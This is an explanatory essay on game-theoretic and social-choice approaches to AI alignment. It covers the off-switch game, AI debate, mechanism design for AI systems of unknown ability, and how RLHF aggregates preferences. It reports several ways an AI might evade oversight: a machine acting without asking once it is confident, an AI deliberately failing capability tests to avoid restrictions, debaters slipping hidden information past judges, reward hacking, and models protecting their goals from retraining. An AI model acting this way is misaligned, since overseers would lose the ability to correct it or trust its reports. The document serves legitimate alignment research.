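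Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners satisfied for now while drifting away from what they really want. If the owners can prevent the drift only by checking the system's work every day, alignment researchers have not finished their job. The boards in the story also have to choose between speed and alignment. Better alignment methods would reduce how much speed a board must give up to keep its system aligned, so fewer boards would be tempted to sacrifice alignment.

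Christiano also doubted that companies would fall far behind their competitors by caring about people. Suppose that investors on average save 99 per cent of their income, while one group saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on human welfare. By his rough estimate, that group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The group would still be vastly richer in absolute terms, and could keep humans safe and comfortable with a tiny part of its wealth. On these figures, competition is dangerous mainly if alignment itself takes a large share of a company's resources.

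Critch answered that failures to coordinate would do a lot of additional harm. He imagined two rival countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture that cares only about efficiency grows slowly enough to escape notice. That country pulls ahead, its rival copies the subculture to keep up, and neither country's leaders can control the subculture. Christiano could not see why the efficiency-minded firms in the two countries would cooperate better than the countries do, since a firm that gave its discoveries to foreign competitors would lose business to firms that sold theirs.

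Christiano has the stronger argument about the Production Web, because Critch never gave a mechanism that would make aligned companies abandon their shareholders without some loss of alignment. Christiano's reply is weaker against the flash war, where a system may carry out exactly the policy that its government chose.

Critch and Christiano ended closer together than they began. Critch wrote that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. He suggested that newcomers consider the interactions among many people and systems, but he wasn't asking Christiano to stop working on alignment. He also agreed that, whatever the release date, it is good to have better alignment methods by then. The two still disagreed about how much these methods change the release date.

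### Two models of when companies release a system

Critch claims that alignment research mainly leads companies to release systems earlier, and he makes similar claims about robustness and preference learning. These claims all depend on how companies decide when to release a system. A small example shows how much his model differs from Christiano's.

Suppose a company's system scores 60 for reliability and gains 2 points a month. In Critch's model, the company releases the system when its reliability reaches 80, which takes ten months. If researchers publish a method that immediately adds 8 points, the system reaches 80 after six months. The public gets it four months earlier, with the same reliability at release.

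In the simplest version of Christiano's model, the company releases the system when reliability and speed add up to a fixed total, say 140. Without the new method, this also takes ten months. With the method, the total starts at 108 and rises by 4 a month, so the company releases it after eight months, with a reliability of 84. Half of the method's 8-point gain goes into a safer product and half into an earlier release.

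| | Month of release | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new method | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| New method, only reliability counts (Critch) | 6 | 80 | 52 |
| New method, reliability counts three times as much as speed | 7 | 82 | 54 |
| New method, both count equally (Christiano) | 8 | 84 | 56 |

Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. In the intermediate case, shown in the third row of results, the outcome moves towards Critch's prediction as the company gives reliability more weight. But the new method brings the release forward in every case. Even if Christiano is right, society gains 4 points of reliability but loses two months of preparation. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what governments would have done with the two months and how much harm the 4 points prevent.

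Christiano noticed a tension between this model, in which companies insist on reliability, and the Production Web, in which they adopt badly aligned systems to gain speed. Critch explained that companies would require whatever level of reliability helps each owner compete, which could be far below what humanity needs to survive. In the example, a score of 80 might satisfy the company but be much too low for everyone else.

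Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, describes this gap in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. A company has little reason to release a very poorly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before anyone has good grounds to trust it. The company gets the profit while the whole world shares the risk of extinction. Krueger calls the range between profitable and trustworthy the "ditch of danger". If a system needs a score of 95 to be trustworthy, every release in the table falls into the ditch. Alignment research could then do harm by making an unusable system profitable, or do good by taking a profitable system past 95. Krueger also dislikes the phrase "alignment tax", because it suggests that a company can pay a certain amount and be sure its system is aligned.

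Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one well-known case to test these models on. People compare an AI model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and later defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the technique mattered little to companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A commenter objected that ChatGPT had just been a huge success, and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and the earlier GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

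If the commenter is right, an alignment method made a product more attractive and sped up the whole industry, as Critch feared. That wouldn't settle whether the method also made the released product better behaved than it would otherwise have been, which is where Critch's and Christiano's models differ. Settling it would require knowing what OpenAI would have released without the method, and when. Critch remarked in 2021 that confidentiality agreements cover much of the information about companies' policies and plans, and he and Christiano left the question open.

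The deployment argument also counts against some coordination research. Suppose the reliability score measures how well a company's delivery robots avoid getting in one another's way. If a better method for training them to cooperate adds 8 points, then in Critch's model the company sends out its fleet four months sooner, and the robots cooperate no better than they would have otherwise. This is close to his own reason for rating multi-agent reinforcement learning so low. Critch later wrote in *Safety isn’t safety without a social model* that the effects of alignment depend on how people apply it, and the same is true of research on cooperation.

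The deployment argument favours work that companies don't need for their products, whichever field it belongs to, so it can't show that coordination research in general is better than alignment research. Critch believes computational social choice fits that description better than alignment does, because large technology companies already try hard to make their systems do what they want. Christiano replied in 2021 that few people were yet working on the alignment problems he cared about, and that a field is hard to expand quickly once the need becomes urgent. He also expected companies to be fairly happy with misaligned systems that pass audits and please the board, in which case commercial pressure would not produce the alignment that safety requires.

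## Game theory used inside alignment methods

Several proposals for aligning AI systems are set up as games. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person whose goal it hasn't been given. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. Economists have also started to apply mechanism design to AI systems that may be hiding what they can do. Any direct contribution from game theory to technical alignment should show up in work like this.

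### The off-switch game

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a cooperative game now usually called an "assistance game". The human and the machine receive the same reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it, so the machine has a reason to watch the human, ask questions and treat corrections as information. Game theory supplies the ideas that a player can have private information and that each player should look for the best response to the other.

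*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this set-up to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, a machine considering an action can take it at once and bypass the human, announce it and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

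Suppose an assistant wants to delete some files that look like duplicates. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that deleting them is worth +10 to the owner, and a 10 per cent chance that they are the only copies, in which case deleting them is worth −20. Deleting them without asking yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the owner always decides correctly, asking first yields 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the owner would allow the deletion in the good case and stop it in the bad one.

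Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, waiting is never worse than the other two options if the human is rational. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision gives the machine free information, which can't make its choice worse on average.

Real owners make mistakes. If this one errs with probability *e*, they block some good deletions and allow some bad ones, so asking yields 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*. That falls below 7, the payoff from deleting without asking, once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. So if the machine puts its owner's error rate at one in five, its expected payoff is higher if it deletes the files without asking. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in a similar way, with two possible preferences and a fixed chance that the human acts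 rationally. The original paper uses a smoother model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but it has the same trade-off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the machine is sometimes right to ignore people. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

The machine tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20:

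| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first | Machine bypasses the human once *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 0.46 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 0.18 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |

A machine that keeps learning about its owner moves down this table. Once it has learned everything it can, it may have no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer. The LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this end point "fully updated deference". It might be acceptable if the machine had learned the owner's preferences perfectly, but it is dangerous if the machine is certain and wrong about them.

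Designers can't avoid this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

### What happens when the machine's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Carey challenged the assumption that the machine's uncertainty covers the right possibilities. In the simplest game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and tells the machine what to do. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine assigns +54 to the −50 outcome. A machine with this error chooses the risky action whatever the human says. In 5 per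 cent of games the result is therefore −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game is worth more than 2, the human's average result is negative under any strategy.

Adding an off switch doesn't help by itself, because the faulty machine is sure that continuing is worth more than stopping and ignores the instruction. If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the human can ask for the safe action, shut the machine down if it disobeys, and earn 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the machine can find a way to avoid the situation in which the switch works.

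Carey points out that an off switch is meant for cases in which every other safeguard has failed. A guarantee that holds only if the machine's beliefs are free of errors is least reliable in those cases. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small component that engineers have checked. The off-switch theorem still holds for a machine that is uncertain about its goal, but it doesn't cover a machine whose designers made a mistake that the machine can't represent.

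The theorem also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a machine that assists a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. A sensible person with less information may stop an action that the machine has good grounds to think is helpful. Letting the two communicate a limited amount never lowers their expected reward, but it can make the machine defer less often. Other researchers have looked for deference that doesn't rely on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a scheme by Aran Nayebi that puts objectives in a strict order of priority and provably meets a set of criteria for accepting correction.

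### Assistance games since 2025

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on very small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Researchers thought planning while uncertain about the goal would take too much computation, and the machine needs an accurate model of how people respond to it. The paper introduces a problem with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the player's plan.

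Their system uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next moves, then searches through possible actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. A simulated player needed 179 block placements and removals with the assistant's help and 245 without it, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others, so it was treating corrections as evidence about the goal, as the theory predicts. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained by RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game.

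*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to language models. In its method, REVOIR, a model lists several guesses about what the user wants and weighs them against the conversation so far. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a possible question and estimates how much better its next action would be with those answers. It asks the question only if the improvement is worth the bother to the user.

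They tested REVOIR on household tasks such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences (for non-dairy milk, for example). When it had examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification the more they reasoned. Another language model simulated the users, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it is not yet known how well it would work with real people.

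Both teams simplified the game by fixing a model of how the human behaves, which left a planning problem for one agent. Game theory gave them a clear definition of good assistance, but most of the solution came from machine learning and decision theory.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, make more use of the interaction itself. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a block at the side fits both shapes, while a block on top fits only the second. The person wants the first shape, so they put a block at the side. A standard robot assumes that people work on the task without considering how their moves affect their helper. It therefore expects someone building the second shape to choose the side half the time, and treats the move as only weak evidence for the first. If the robot began more than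 two-thirds sure of the second shape, nothing the person does on that turn will stop it from building the wrong one.

A robot that expects people to choose informative moves does better. It infers that anyone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning gives the best strategy for the whole game. Assistance games outside that class are still intractable in general.

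Developers have mostly not adopted assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues described pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF as the dominant way to train general assistants, and assistance games as poorly studied. They proposed training a language model in an assistance game as future work. REVOIR guides an existing model while it is working, without training it.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. The game is zero-sum, so each system is rewarded for exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If they are, honesty is the winning strategy, and developers can use the judge's verdicts as a training signal. Since Christiano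 helped propose debate, his doubts about research on many stakeholders don't extend to games as a tool for training.

Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 pages of accounts add up to a certain total, and the other says the total is wrong. The judge has time to check only one page. The first debater must give a subtotal for each half of the accounts, and the second chooses the half that contains the error. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after ten rounds, one page is left, and the judge adds it up. If the total is false, the first debater loses as long as the second can always find the half with the error.

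Irving, Christiano and Amodei compared debate with results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge whose working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size can check answers to problems in the class NP by reading one written argument. A completed sudoku, for example, is hard to find but easy to check. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters instead, they can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Many board games pose such problems, such as whether White can force a win. The judge could never search every line of play, but can learn the answer by watching two perfect players finish one game. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe the general lesson as a weak verifier judging computations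 that it could not perform itself.

Perfect play in a debate may need more computation than is feasible. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version of debate that is feasible for the debaters as well. The first debater works through a long computation, some of whose steps may call for human judgement, and states the probability of each next result. The second debater may stop the debate at any step that looks wrong. The judge then tests only that step, by sampling, and whoever was right about it wins. If the claim is true, an honest first debater wins at least two-thirds of the time against any opponent.

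The number of samples depends on how much small errors in single steps can change the final answer, not directly on the number of steps. With the constants that Holland and colleagues give for the protocol, one check could still require millions of samples. The theorem therefore shows how the judge's workload grows, but doesn't provide a procedure that anyone could run with human judges. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues this work on how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect.

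The second debater still has to find the faulty step. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater might split a claim into 100 smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, so that neither side can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has the second debater put a probability on each claim instead of picking out the false one. In this example it could give every claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. To win, the first debater would have to show which of those estimates is wrong, but it doesn't know which claim is false either. The guarantee also assumes that the honest argument is stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates.

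Holland and colleagues raise a different objection. A debater can usually win with many different true arguments, and it may choose among them for its own reasons. For example, an AI system that correctly argues that a bridge is safe could pick evidence that also makes one construction firm look good. They show that a debater can pass on a little hidden information in each round and still win, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge can therefore reach a correct verdict and still be misled about other things. Their proposed remedy, a check for deviations that persist over several rounds, limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

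### Debate with real judges

The theorems assume that the judge gets the last small step right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well judges evaluate ordinary arguments. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments used 507 human judges, each of whom saw only one debate.

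| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, after a debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people more than a single adviser did, since the adviser argued for whichever answer it had been assigned. But guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6 per cent accuracy is a poor basis for training a powerful system. Carro and colleagues chose topics and judges so that about half the judges would start with a false general belief, which makes the task harder than usual. They also asked some people about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy on it rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but a change of that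 size could easily be due to chance.

The results for AI judges were mixed. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in most settings debate made no reliable difference. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help either. When similar AI judges discussed a case, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. These results matter because human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would want AI models to judge most training debates.

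These experiments don't test the theorems directly, because the debaters exchanged short speeches instead of narrowing their disagreement to one step that the judge could check. Carro and colleagues report that earlier studies found debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. Without that advantage, debate does not consistently beat a judge who answers the question without one.

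Training experiments provide better evidence that debate could become an alignment method. According to Carro and colleagues, Zachary Kenton and others produced the first evidence in 2026 that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with a standard method that trains on feedback from an AI model. Reward hacking is when a model exploits flaws in how its trainers measure success. In another 2026 experiment, training against a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Research on debate has therefore got further with language models than research on assistance games, but these experiments do not show that any company relies on debate to align a released product.

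Game theory contributed debate's contest format and the idea of looking for an equilibrium in which honesty is the winning strategy. The proofs about what a judge can verify come mostly from complexity theory. A critic of bargaining research could accept all of this, since a developer sets up the debate between two systems and nobody has to negotiate.

### Designing rules for an AI of unknown ability

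*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies economic theory most directly. It considers a developer who doesn't know an AI system's goals or capabilities. The developer commits to rules that set the system's rewards or permissions based on what it reports about itself. A report can be a statement or a score on a test before release. Good rules give the system an incentive both to report honestly and to act as recommended afterwards.

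Bergemann and colleagues' central premise is that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, a model that can write a working program can still fail a programming test on purpose. A high score therefore proves that a model is at least that capable, while a low score proves very little. They cite tests from 2024 in which models deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

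The payoffs in this game are simple. Let θ be the right action in the circumstances and *a* the action the AI takes. The human's payoff is −(*a* − θ)², so large errors reduce it much more than small ones. The AI's payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. If θ is the share of a budget that a job needs, an AI with a bias of 0.2 always gets its highest payoff by spending an extra 0.2 of the budget.

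The human can't observe θ, but can set a spending limit. A low limit prevents waste but also blocks spending that some jobs need. If every need from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the best limit for an AI with a known bias *b* is 1 − *b*. Raising it further would allow more waste than useful spending. If the AI can't spend that much, its own ability sets the limit.

Suppose there are two models, one weaker and one stronger, and the developer can't tell them apart without a test. The bias may fall or rise with ability.

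| Case | Model | Most it can spend | Bias | Best limit if the developer knew the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model is less biased | Weaker | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| | Stronger | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stronger model is more biased | Weaker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| | Stronger | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first case, the developer can offer a limit of 0.9 to any model that passes the hard test and 0.6 to any model that fails. The stronger model passes because its objective favors spending freely. The weaker model's objective also favors the higher limit, but it can't pass. Each model therefore gets the limit the developer would have chosen with full knowledge.

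In the second case, the developer wants to give the stronger model the lower limit. But if passing the test leads to a limit of 0.6 and failing it leads to 0.8, the stronger model will fail on purpose. Only limits that never fall as the score rises prevent this. The developer's best option is to set one limit for both models, which is about 0.71 if the two are equally likely. The test doesn't help, because the developer could have chosen that limit without it.

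Bergemann and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a continuous range of abilities. If bias goes up and down as ability grows, the best rule sets the same limit for all models in some middle range of ability and relaxes it for those that prove they are very capable.

The paper compares the rules in its theoretical model to the published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which link permission to release an AI model to its test results. The companies adopted these policies before the theory existed, so the policies are not examples of developers using it. But the theory does point to a possible weakness, because a strategic AI model has a reason to score low if safety requirements become stricter as measured ability rises. How serious this is depends on whether more capable AI models are also more biased, which researchers would have to measure because mechanism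 design can't establish it.

### What the result assumes

This approach assumes that the model's preferences are stable enough for incentives to work. If a system wanted one thing during a test and something else when a customer phrased a request differently, its test score would be weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit. Bergemann and colleagues defend the assumption partly by treating preferences as shorthand for consistent behaviour. They cite studies in which GPT models often made consistent choices and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. They also concede that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as holding for a given prompt.

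A related difficulty is that a reward in reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas a bonus gives an employee a new reason to act without changing who they are. The spending limit avoids much of this problem because it restricts what the AI can do instead of relying on the AI to value a reward. But several of the paper's other results depend on rewards that only add to what the AI already wants.

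The sandbagging result also assumes that the developer knows how bias varies with ability, sticks to the announced rules and can enforce the limit. It further assumes that the AI knows exactly which action is right and acts only once. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised and say that long sequences of actions will be harder to analyse. Their general approach does allow for Christiano's warning about mismatched motives, because they treat the AI's preferences as unknown from the start.

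Another of their examples shows how far the mathematics can be from practice. A weaker AI, which may itself be biased, learns a stronger AI's bias and chooses the stronger AI's rewards from a menu written by the human. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu that always leads the stronger AI to the human's preferred action, provided the weaker one's bias stays within a known bound. If the weaker AI misreports, the stronger one sometimes takes an extreme action that the weaker one strongly disfavors. In their illustration, the right action lies between 0 and 1, and the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8. Honest reports never trigger these extreme actions in the model, but a single mistaken report could trigger one in a real system.

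### What the Alignment Project asks of economists

The Alignment Project, which funded this work, has a list of questions for economists and game theorists. UK AISI hopes these researchers will show whether alignment methods keep working as models become more capable, and inspire new methods with their ways of framing the problem. It especially wants new abstractions and tests of how much existing proposals depend on their assumptions.

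UK AISI asks several questions about debate, including when debate fails if the debaters have aims of their own, and whether its equilibrium changes if they have limits other than computing power. It also asks what "more capable" should mean when one model supervises another, and whether some meanings would make such supervision impossible. Economists have studied similar problems, in which experts choose what to tell a client. One question is whether restricting the form of an AI's messages would lead a deceptive system to reveal more.

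In most economic models, an adviser's goals stay fixed, but developers can use training to change an AI system's goals in response to its answers. A system that knows this may give whatever answers protect its current goals. UK AISI asks how this would affect debate. The question also applies to any other mechanism that assumes stable preferences, including the spending limits above.

UK AISI also asks how well safety rules hold up when an AI system can take actions that nobody anticipated, and it revisits the contract problem in which an agent might do severe harm. Another question is what developers would lose by training systems to care only about the near future, which might make the systems less inclined to seek power but also less useful. Since AI systems may be able to read parts of one another's code, UK AISI also asks how much they should be able to see to encourage cooperation without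 making collusion easier.

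## Social choice theory and training on many people's preferences

Companies usually train AI models on the judgements of many people. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons of answers, then train the AI model to produce answers that score highly. Because the reward model gives each answer a single score, it combines the raters' rankings into one ranking, including when they disagree. A procedure that does this is a voting rule, so the developer is using one even if nobody at the company chose it.

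### How fitting a score becomes a vote

The standard method for fitting the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like the ratings of chess players. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

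Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an answer 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place.

| Answer | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer A to C.

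Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. At the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, because if an answer won more comparisons than the model predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. In this example, the scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

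| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's two figures add up to 120 per cent in both columns, which matches its Borda score of 1.2. But the model gets every comparison wrong and predicts that most raters prefer B to A.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and each answer's score can vary freely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating players in tournaments.

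B may be a reasonable winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent of raters rank A last. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, though its critics complain that these are often bland. A developer who preferred the majority's favourite could replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting the scores. A would then win both its contests and come first, as it would under the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many contests they win. This step can therefore change which answer the model learns to give. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers' pipelines include it, treating the minority's labels as noise.

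### Some weaknesses of the Borda count

If raters had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. Adding C makes B the winner, even though everyone thinks C is worse than B. C might just be a clumsier wording of B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider this a particular concern for chatbots, which can easily produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but somebody then has to decide how to measure similarity.

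Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 per cent who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2. Some rules are harder to manipulate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the developer uses the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way.

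Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule that can combine any set of rankings can't satisfy two modest conditions unless one person dictates the result. The rule must rank A above B if everyone does, and its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count breaks the second condition, because adding C can change how it ranks A and B. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proved similar results for cases in which the rule uses only a sample of people and issues, as in AI training. Reasonable rules can also give different results from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner.

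Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer ones. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning them is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average, but raters prefer the answer without them in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone. They also point out that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because a few people with extreme views might then decide how the model behaves.

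### Preference cycles and Nash learning

The three flatmates who couldn't agree on curry, pasta or soup pose a different problem. Suppose an assistant recommends dinner, and 100 raters split in much the same way:

- 34 rank curry above pasta above soup.
- 33 rank pasta above soup above curry.
- 33 rank soup above curry above pasta.

The majorities again form a cycle, with 67 raters preferring curry to pasta, 67 preferring pasta to soup, and 66 preferring soup to curry. No set of scores can match all three majorities.

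Bradley–Terry fitting gives the three dishes almost equal scores, with curry just ahead. If the developer trains the assistant hard enough to maximise the score, it will always recommend curry, although 66 of the 100 raters prefer soup to curry. If one rater moves from the first group to the second, pasta scores highest and the assistant will always recommend that instead.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing the score with a preference model, which compares two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This sets up a game in which two AI models compete to give the answer that people prefer. Developers look for the equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time.

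In the dinner example, the equilibrium is to recommend curry 34 per cent of the time, pasta 32 per cent and soup 34 per cent. If one rater switches as before, the shares become 34, 34 and 32 per cent, so a small change in the raters' views changes the recommendations only slightly. Voting theorists already knew this solution as a maximal lottery.

During training, a preference model compares the model's responses with those from a blend of its current and original versions, and that judgment is the reward. Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this on summarising text and used another language model to compare the summaries with those from ordinary RLHF. The experiment shows that the method can be used to train a language model, but it is weak evidence about which summaries people would prefer.

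Nash learning doesn't always serve minorities better. In the example with answers A, B and C, a majority prefers A to each of the others, so the equilibrium is to give A every time, even though 40 per cent of raters like it least. Halpern and colleagues report a more general argument for Nash learning. Comparisons don't show how much people care, so any rule may choose an answer whose average benefit is far below the best available. Researchers measure this gap by dividing the best possible average benefit by the average benefit achieved. When raters reliably choose what benefits them more, Nash learning has about the lowest worst-case ratio that any rule can guarantee from anonymous comparisons. The worst-case ratio for ordinary reward fitting, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, is at least about twice as high.

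### When a reward model overrules everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, meaning that if every rater prefers one answer to another, it ranks the preferred answer higher. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it can't give every answer its own independent score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that the usual ways of fitting the weights can violate unanimity. These methods can also fail to produce the ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some weights would produce it.

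Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens using an example with only one rater. In everyday terms, suppose the rater cares a lot about accuracy and a little about detail, but most pairs in the data differ a lot in detail and hardly at all in accuracy. If the total weight is limited, the best fit puts nearly all of it on detail, because that explains most of the rater's choices. The model then prefers a slightly more detailed answer to a slightly more accurate one, though the rater would choose the more accurate one. With several raters, their disagreements can limit the weights in the same way.

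Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures. It fills the ranking from the top, taking answers in order of how many majority contests they win. If no set of weights could put an answer in the next open place without overruling a unanimous preference, the rule skips that answer until a later place.

Later work looked for simpler fixes. Hollender and Kraiczy found that a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a fix, because unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They also proved that the simple model respects unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, fitted the weights with an explicit penalty for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences. On real data from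 a deliberation exercise, this reduced the number of violations by 16 per cent compared with the standard fit.

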